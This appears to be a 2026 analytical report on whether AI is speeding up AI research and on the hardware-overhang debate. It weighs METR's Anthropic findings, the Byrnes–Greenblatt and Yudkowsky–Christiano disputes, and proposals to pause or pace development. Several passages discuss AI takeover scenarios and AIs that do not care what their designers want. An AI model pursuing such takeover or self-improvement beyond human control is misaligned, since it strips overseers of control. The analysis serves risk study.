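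In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Research may also speed up by less than individual work does, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

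Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80 per cent gives AI too much of the credit. If AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computers on which to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but the compute used for experiments could still have grown faster. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

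software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose the pace of software progress has doubled. If research compute stayed on its old trend, labour must have risen by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If research compute rose as much as labour, each only had to double. In that case, AI directly accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent reduces AI's share to 44 per cent.

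AI may also deserve credit for the part of Anthropic's acceleration that came from extra compute, since Anthropic would have had less use for that compute without AI. But an AGI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips couldn't add compute as it produced more ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while research compute stays fixed speeds up software progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

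Tadepalli's calculation depends on Anthropic having expanded its research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI, which outsiders can't check. Chips are scarce, so a company that wants more for experiments may have to pay higher prices or take them from training and customers. If Anthropic added less compute than the formula recommends, AI's share would be closer to METR's figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate their compute. A record of research compute going back to early 2024 would help greatly to settle this dispute.

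METR's finding about bottlenecks may not apply to an AGI on fixed hardware. A company may see no shortage ahead because it can keep buying computers for its experiments, but an AGI without that option might run into one quickly.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) draws a much more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Cotra first works out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become.

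AI progress comes from training compute as well as software. If each used to contribute half and only software sped up, software progress would have to become three times as fast to double the overall pace, since half of three plus half of one is two. Cotra estimates the required software speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute has not sped up, labour must increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

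The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so research labour has to keep growing faster than it used to just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so the help from AI must keep increasing. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI might be multiplying research labour by about ten. This would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, which would help far more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

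If better AI continues to speed up the research that produces better AI, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's employees, but the agreement is weak evidence. Cotra assumed that compute for experiments did not speed up. If it grew as fast as labour, as Tadepalli suggests, the calculation does not need the squaring step, and a two- to threefold increase in both labour and compute would have been enough at the start. The staff estimate is also too informal to confirm either calculation.

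A tenfold increase in labour also gives some reason to doubt the extrapolation. If Anthropic needed that much extra labour to double its pace, then on fixed hardware it would need another very large increase to double it again. The naive extrapolation works only if each improvement in AI raises research labour enough to produce the next one. This is the same condition as returns to software research above 1, and a single year's doubling doesn't show that it holds.

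### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

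A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, appeared to contradict this. In an interview that The News International reported in November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large part of the research while the overall pace stays the same, because the pace would otherwise have fallen. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work, or using a looser definition of self-improvement than the October report did. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but even the trend can't show what would have happened without AI.

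The difference between the two companies is a reason not to treat Anthropic's doubling as typical. A company's models do not necessarily improve faster when AI writes most of its code. Some of the difference may come from measurement, since each company used its own index, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Such comparisons are also becoming less reliable, because Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly contain tasks that its best models nearly always solve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

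### Davidson's reading, stage by stage

Tom Davidson, whose growth models put the chance of acceleration only slightly above even, revised his views a week after METR published its report. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he separates two conclusions that readers might draw: that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and that progress will keep accelerating after it does.

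Davidson updated strongly towards earlier full automation because AI was already much better at research than he had realised, and was also improving faster. A doubling of progress is good evidence of both, even if it never leads to a further doubling.

An intelligence explosion also needs a feedback loop strong enough for progress to speed up on fixed compute. Davidson divides this loop into three stages.

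The first stage is the gain in research labour a company gets when its AI scores higher on the capabilities index. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the index had recently brought a large increase in quality-adjusted labour.

**From labour to total research effort.** More labour might achieve little if researchers are short of compute for experiments. Some economists hold a strong version of this view, in which progress can only go as fast as the slower-growing input. An acceleration in labour alone should then have made hardly any difference, so Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strong version. The doubling doesn't rule out a shortage that begins later, when AI has multiplied labour much further, and Davidson had always found this version the most plausible. It also doesn't show how much progress would have slowed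 if training runs had stopped growing, since some methods work well only at larger scales. Davidson changed his view of this stage only slightly.

The third stage is how much AI improves for a given increase in total research effort. Some of the recent progress came from discoveries that temporarily made improvement easier, such as those in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This suggests that research effort brings somewhat larger returns than Davidson had thought. If AI caused most of the acceleration by adding labour, higher returns explain less of it, and the estimate of returns should rise only slightly.

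The first and third stages are thus competing explanations for the same observation. Someone who doubts that AI added much labour should attribute the faster progress to each unit of research effort achieving more. According to Davidson, anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must become more confident in at least one stage.

Tadepalli's argument, published sixteen days later, offers a way around this. Davidson's case against strong bottlenecks assumes that labour accelerated and compute did not. If Anthropic's research compute also accelerated, progress should have sped up even under strong bottlenecks. The second stage would then not really have been tested, and Davidson's small update on it should be even smaller.

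Davidson considers the evidence for accelerating progress real but not overwhelming, and thinks the outcome "still could go either way." He thinks full automation would probably make AI progress two to three times faster even without sustained acceleration, and doubts that the world could handle that.

### Improvements that AI has made to AI software

An overall rate of progress combines thousands of changes, so it shows little about the waste AI is removing. Individual cases are easier to interpret because each has a fixed task and a measured result.

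In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used to train Google's Gemini models, which made the kernel, the small program that runs that operation on the chip, 23 per cent faster. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, by up to 32.5 per cent. It also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

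The faster matrix kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent. Its 23 per cent speed-up removed about 19 per cent of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of training time. Even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved no more than that 5 per cent. *Why AI may not foom* described this problem of many separate processes.

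In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an AI agent control of a whole training program. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained a small language model for five minutes, and kept the change if the model predicted text better. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a larger model, together cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, about 11 per cent.

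Karpathy had already tuned this program by hand, so the agent was doing more than fixing careless mistakes. But about 97 per cent of its attempts failed, and it could make so many only because each one took five minutes. The same search on a leading model would take far too much compute, so an AI would have to rely on small tests.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how quickly people find such improvements with AI's help. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much of an improvement either is over working alone. It was also a pilot, and participants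 could check their results immediately by running the script.

In nearly all these cases, the AI could measure its results quickly. Measuring the speed of a kernel or the loss of a small model takes minutes, whereas a new training method for a leading model might take months to evaluate. AI is therefore probably worse at the rest of AI research than these gains suggest.

### What these gains imply about the remaining inefficiency

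Any efficiency gain on the same hardware shows that the earlier software was at least that far from optimal. Google's engineers had strong reasons to perfect their kernels, and AI still made one of them 23 per cent faster. Companies have therefore not removed all the waste from their software, but a 23 per cent gain is far smaller than a factor of a million.

Anthropic's overall progress suggests a larger minimum. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with software contributing half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If the overall pace doubled while training compute kept to its old trend, software must have improved about thirtyfold in the year to October 2026. If the pace was 1.1 times the old one, which is METR's lowest alternative estimate, software improved about fourfold. The software of October 2025 was then at least 4 to 30 times less efficient than it could have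 been, depending on the pace.

These figures are rough, and they don't directly measure the gains possible on fixed hardware. Anthropic's training runs were still growing, so some of the gain may have come from methods that only help in larger runs. Some probably came from better data, and some from training that improves benchmark scores more than general ability.

The speed of improvement is even weaker evidence of how far away the ceiling is. In Davidson and Houlden's model with median values, software starts out improving at the same pace whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away. After eight doublings, it doubles every 9.7 days with the near ceiling and every 9.0 days with the far one. An observer would have to detect this difference of about 7 per cent in pace to tell which ceiling applies. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is much wider than that.

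A lasting slowdown would be more informative. If software progress kept slowing while research labour and compute kept growing, algorithms might be near their ceiling. But researchers might also have exhausted one set of methods before finding the next, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Partial automation is also likely to make the first AGI less inefficient, because people working with weaker AI will have removed some of the waste before it arrives. If software now improves thirtyfold a year, two more years at that rate would improve it about a thousandfold before any AI could do all the research by itself. The same evidence that makes full automation look closer therefore suggests that less waste will remain when it happens.

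## The hardware overhang debate

So far, this report has used "hardware overhang" to mean that existing chips can run many copies of a powerful AI as soon as the software is ready. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses the term the same way. The alternative is that the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive.

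Other writers use the term differently. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that the term has no agreed definition and recommends either explaining it or avoiding it. The post suggests defining an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By this definition, an overhang grows if companies keep buying chips during a pause in training larger models. Training a model also creates an overhang, because the chips that trained it can run copies of it once training ends.

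Wasteful software enlarges the overhang in each of these situations, but in different ways. When an AGI is wasteful to run, better software can multiply the number of copies that existing chips can run. The LessWrong wiki's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang in these terms, as a situation where new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier ones did. Wasteful training enlarges the overhang more directly, because a company needs a larger cluster of chips to produce the AGI and can then use the whole cluster to run copies. During a pause, researchers can keep removing waste by experimenting on small models, so the first large training run afterwards benefits from better software as well as more chips.

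### How many copies the training hardware could run

Forethought assumed that the first AI able to fully automate AI research would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the hardware performs

10²⁸ FLOP ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

Suppose each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a rough estimate for the brain, to do the work of one person. The training hardware can then run about 1.2 million copies as soon as training ends. If better software reduces the compute each copy needs tenfold, the same chips can run about 12 million.

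The result depends almost entirely on the assumed running cost:

| FLOP per second for one human-equivalent worker | Copies when training ends | Copies after a tenfold software gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 120 million | 1.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 120 | 1,200 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) made a similar calculation from real hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 H100 chips. By devrandom's figures, one H100 can generate 2,000 tokens a second, enough to run 50 copies of the model at 40 tokens a second each. The training cluster could therefore run about 1.2 million copies at once.

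This matches the number in the table only by coincidence. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a copy of Llama 3 uses only about 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, nearly 180 times less than the estimate for the brain, and Meta's cluster was far smaller than the one in the example. Llama 3 also can't do a professional's job. devrandom assumes that the ratio of training hardware to running hardware will be about the same for an AGI. But an early AGI might have to reason at great length or attempt each task hundreds of times, which would put it in one of the table's lower rows.

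The number of copies also depends on how inefficient training is. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, but did thirty years of learning in 100 days, would need hardware that could run only about 110 copies, the ratio of the two periods. The other factor of ten thousand in the example comes from assuming that training takes 10²⁸ FLOP instead of the 10²⁴ in a human lifetime. A very efficient first AGI would therefore need only a small training cluster, but its owner could still rent the many chips that other companies had bought for less efficient AI.

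A million copies would not do a million times as much research as one, because they would have to share the chips with their own experiments and probably with the company's customers.

### The case for a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects AGI to come from a kind of algorithm nobody has found yet. Byrnes studies how an AI could learn as a brain does, and thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence. On this view, AI companies are using enormous amounts of computation and labour to make up for the lack of a fairly simple idea. Byrnes's evidence that such an idea exists is the human cortex, described as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. People with the same brain design took up farming, science and rocketry, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. The instructions for building that brain also fit into a small genome.

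Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could train a human-level AGI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. The largest of those models took on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the AGI would take about 10²¹, far below the usual estimate of the brain's computation over a human lifetime. Once the new approach was clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects that by then there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed.

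Byrnes argues that so little research would be enough because the new AI would not get its abilities by imitating human text. Imitation gives a language model human knowledge quickly, but offers no obvious way to go much further. Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which learned Go without studying human games. Bringing such a program up to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman takes very little more.

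Byrnes also asks what could hold the new AI back at human level. If chips were plentiful, developers could easily give it more speed, more copies and a larger network. A gradual takeoff therefore needs some other obstacle that takes years to remove but doesn't stop the AI from doing impressive things, and Byrnes can't see what that obstacle would be.

Byrnes's scenario differs somewhat from the argument from waste, because the waste is in today's methods and people remove it when they discover the new algorithm. The first AGI could therefore be efficient from the start, and it wouldn't need to improve itself for takeoff to be fast. In terms of Bostrom's relation, recalcitrance would be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. However, the post does not defend its estimate of one graphics card, and Byrnes offers the 0 to 30 person-years as a hunch.

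Yudkowsky defended a related view in a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argued that a system can contain 95 per cent of a technology and produce almost none of its effects. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of what makes a human brain work, but they don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also returned to the nuclear reactor, where two nearly identical designs can have a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001, and the chain reaction dies out in the first but grows in the second.

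Abundant chips make such thresholds more dangerous. Evolution could enlarge hominid brains only slowly, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a developer with a working artificial brain could make one a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many graphics chips. The larger version might then think more about its own design than its inventors ever had.

### The case for continuity

The main reply is that a slightly worse AI would have used the same chips earlier. Suppose the first software able to do a professional's job needs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at best, so each copy would need at least 10,000 chips. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, a copy would cost 20,000 dollars an hour to run, and hardly anyone would use it. If the software then became ten times more efficient each year, the cost would take four years to fall to 2 dollars an hour. That would give four years'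 warning before a million copies were affordable, and weaker, cheaper systems would have spread through the economy in the meantime.

In this example, inefficiency slows takeoff by making the first AGI too expensive to matter much. devrandom similarly argues that if weaker models can together do what an AGI does, at a higher hardware cost, then AGI arrives sooner and with a smaller overhang.

Christiano argued for continuity in a 2018 essay, which was the starting point for his exchange with Yudkowsky. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that people will invest heavily in any AI that is close to being transformative. If a company could build an AI that would take over the world, somebody could probably have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending half as much on a weaker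 one. He also thought that an AI capable of explosive self-improvement in a day would have had a predecessor years earlier that could do the same in a month.

Christiano rejected chimpanzees as a counterexample because evolution did not select them for skill with technology. Developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can, so he expected its usefulness to rise more smoothly. He granted that a single project can leap ahead when somebody finds a missing trick, but he expected this to be much rarer at the forefront of a field, where well-funded teams have already found the easy gains. He attributed the sudden progress in Go to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led.

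Yudkowsky replied that Christiano assumed smooth progress by default without showing why AI should follow that pattern. This is a fair criticism of the general argument, since investors can pay only for improvements they know how to look for. But Yudkowsky's examples show only that some technologies have thresholds. They don't show that AI has one between systems that are merely useful and systems that can take over.

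Chess shows that a large overhang need not produce a jump. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish, a modern chess program, plays about as well on a personal computer from 1994, so personal computers were powerful enough for world-class chess years before anyone had the software. There was still no jump, because programmers found better algorithms gradually and the first machine to beat the champion was large and expensive.

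### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt applied the continuity argument to Byrnes's scenario. He argued that before researchers have a complete version of the new algorithm, they will have a weaker, less efficient one, which they may combine with language models. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

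Byrnes asked what the obstacle would be, and Greenblatt answered that it was efficiency itself. An early version might need a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. A simple central idea doesn't make this research quick. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but people still needed years of work to develop one.

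Greenblatt also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs both took many years to progress from weak human play to the best human play. From the published training curves, Greenblatt estimated that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best one. The largest AI training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would take two to three and a half years if developers were already using all the chips they could get. A developer with a large stock of existing chips could make that increase in one step. Greenblatt acknowledged that computation could grow fairly fast if the data centres built for language models were still available.

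Byrnes answered that the weaker versions would exist but attract little attention, because the new approach would look impressive only once it did things language models can't. By then its developers would be nearly finished. Byrnes compared the new algorithm to AlphaGo, and language models to the Go programs before it. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies something quite different from a superintelligence on a gaming card. Language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new algorithm would then beat the best humans after a year or two on vast computing resources.

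Another participant doubted that the brain's algorithm would be useless until it was complete. Evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain must have helped on its own. If there are around twenty such parts, a system with only some of them might be an AGI that is extremely expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person. A third commenter objected that although inventors developed the steam engine gradually, engineers who copy one piece by piece may find that it doesn't work until they add the last piece.

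I find Greenblatt's position more plausible, because Byrnes's argument requires the amounts of research and computation to both be unusually small. But Greenblatt's reply assumes that somebody will try the inefficient version at great expense. If researchers develop the new algorithm only in small experiments and nobody thinks it is worth running on a large cluster, the first large run could produce the jump that Byrnes expects.

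### Whether chips or ideas are the limit

Inefficiency can therefore support either side of the debate. If developers know how to build an AGI but can barely afford the chips, an inefficient design limits them to a few slow, expensive copies, and the AGI's influence grows as software improves and chips get cheaper. If they have plenty of chips but lack a necessary idea, the inefficiency of their current methods means that finding it will bring a large improvement, which they will already have the hardware to use.

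The claim that a slightly worse AI would have used the same chips works well when chips limit progress, but less well when the limit is a missing idea. An AI built before the idea is discovered can't exploit the hardware, and one built just after already has the advantage. The argument therefore requires the idea to arrive in parts that are each useful.

Training and running an AGI can also have different limits. A company might use all its compute to train an AGI but need little to run each copy, as in the second row of the table. A shortage of chips would have delayed the AGI's arrival, but the company could still run a million copies on the first day. Those copies would be a shock only if the previous model had been much less capable, since the company could have run a similar number of copies of that model.

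For language models, chips look like the tighter limit. Companies have expanded their training runs as fast as they could, and AI has gradually taken over parts of their research, much as Christiano described. But this is not evidence about an algorithm nobody has found. The late discovery of hints in the NanoGPT speedrun shows that thousands of people can overlook an idea that works on hardware they already have.

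A continuous takeoff can also be very fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with AIs potentially taking over within 6 to 12 months. If AI does the research, the tenfold gains in the example above might take weeks instead of years, and four years of warning would shrink to a few months.

### Whether a pause builds up overhang

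The dispute affects policy because some people oppose a pause in AI development on the ground that chips would accumulate during it. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years but don't restrict chip production. If the supply of chips keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, it will be 11 times as large when the ban ends. If research on small models keeps raising efficiency 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured at a fixed budget, software will be 2.5 times as efficient. The first run after the ban could then use 27 times as much effective compute as the last run before it.

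This makes the step larger, but it does not make AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Without the ban, companies would have had at least as many chips after two years and probably better software. They would also have released several intermediate models that people could have learned from. The harm from the overhang is the loss of that experience, and anyone who favours a pause has to argue that two years of preparation are more valuable. The step would also be smaller than 27-fold if chipmakers built fewer factories because their customers couldn't train larger models.

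The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, responds to the overhang argument in a section titled *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It describes the opposing view as the claim that AI should advance as fast as possible, because if the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's computers, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them. The supplement first objects that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that occupies much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster and more intelligent AIs could follow soon after. The supplement adds that if only training needs that much hardware, the overhang appears anyway when training ends.

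Both points are sound, and both depend on the inefficiency that was supposed to make AI manageable. If an AI uses most of the world's computers because its software is inefficient, a more efficient successor would have a great deal of computing power to spare. Racing to build AI keeps it close to the hardware's limit only as long as the software doesn't improve.

The supplement supports the efficiency claim by comparing a data centre's electricity use with a person's. As in the earlier comparison between a brain and a graphics chip, hardware explains part of the difference, and a data centre can also run a great many copies at once.

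Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further objection that doesn't depend on thresholds. They argue that nobody knows how to make AIs reliably care about what their designers want, and that building more capable AIs as early as possible doesn't solve this. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then set out to build far more computing hardware. A defender could reply that new chips don't add to the overhang if companies immediately use them for larger models. This does avoid a stock of chips waiting for a larger training run, but a more efficient algorithm could still run on every existing chip, including those already in use.

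If Byrnes is right, there is already enough hardware for hundreds of millions of AGIs, so neither two more years of chip production nor a ban on large training runs would make much difference. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Worry about a pause makes the most sense if progress instead depends on ever larger training runs.

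### Anthropic's delayed training run

A small case arose in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down without stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues.

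Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic would thus make up the other 39 or 40 days or so. The delayed run can start with whatever improvements researchers find while they wait, and other companies don't have to wait.

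The delay also adds very little overhang. If Anthropic's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, it will grow about 15 per cent in six weeks. The case therefore can't show what would follow a long pause, but it does show that stopping one large run is different from stopping progress. When much of the progress comes from better software, a policy that doesn't restrict software research will delay progress only a little.

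Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days in the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

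Waiting periods create their own overhang, because a better AI researcher exists but nobody is allowed to use it. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. After a two-week wait, the unused improvement is small, but a ban of several years could produce the jump he described. Christiano nevertheless now calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The two positions are consistent if what people learn during the pause matters more than the size of the jump after it.

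Another proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have AI companies move chips from research on new capabilities to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In one of their examples, that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute. The company would still have the chips, so it could more than triple its research compute almost immediately if it abandoned the limit. Larsen and Dean think the year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.
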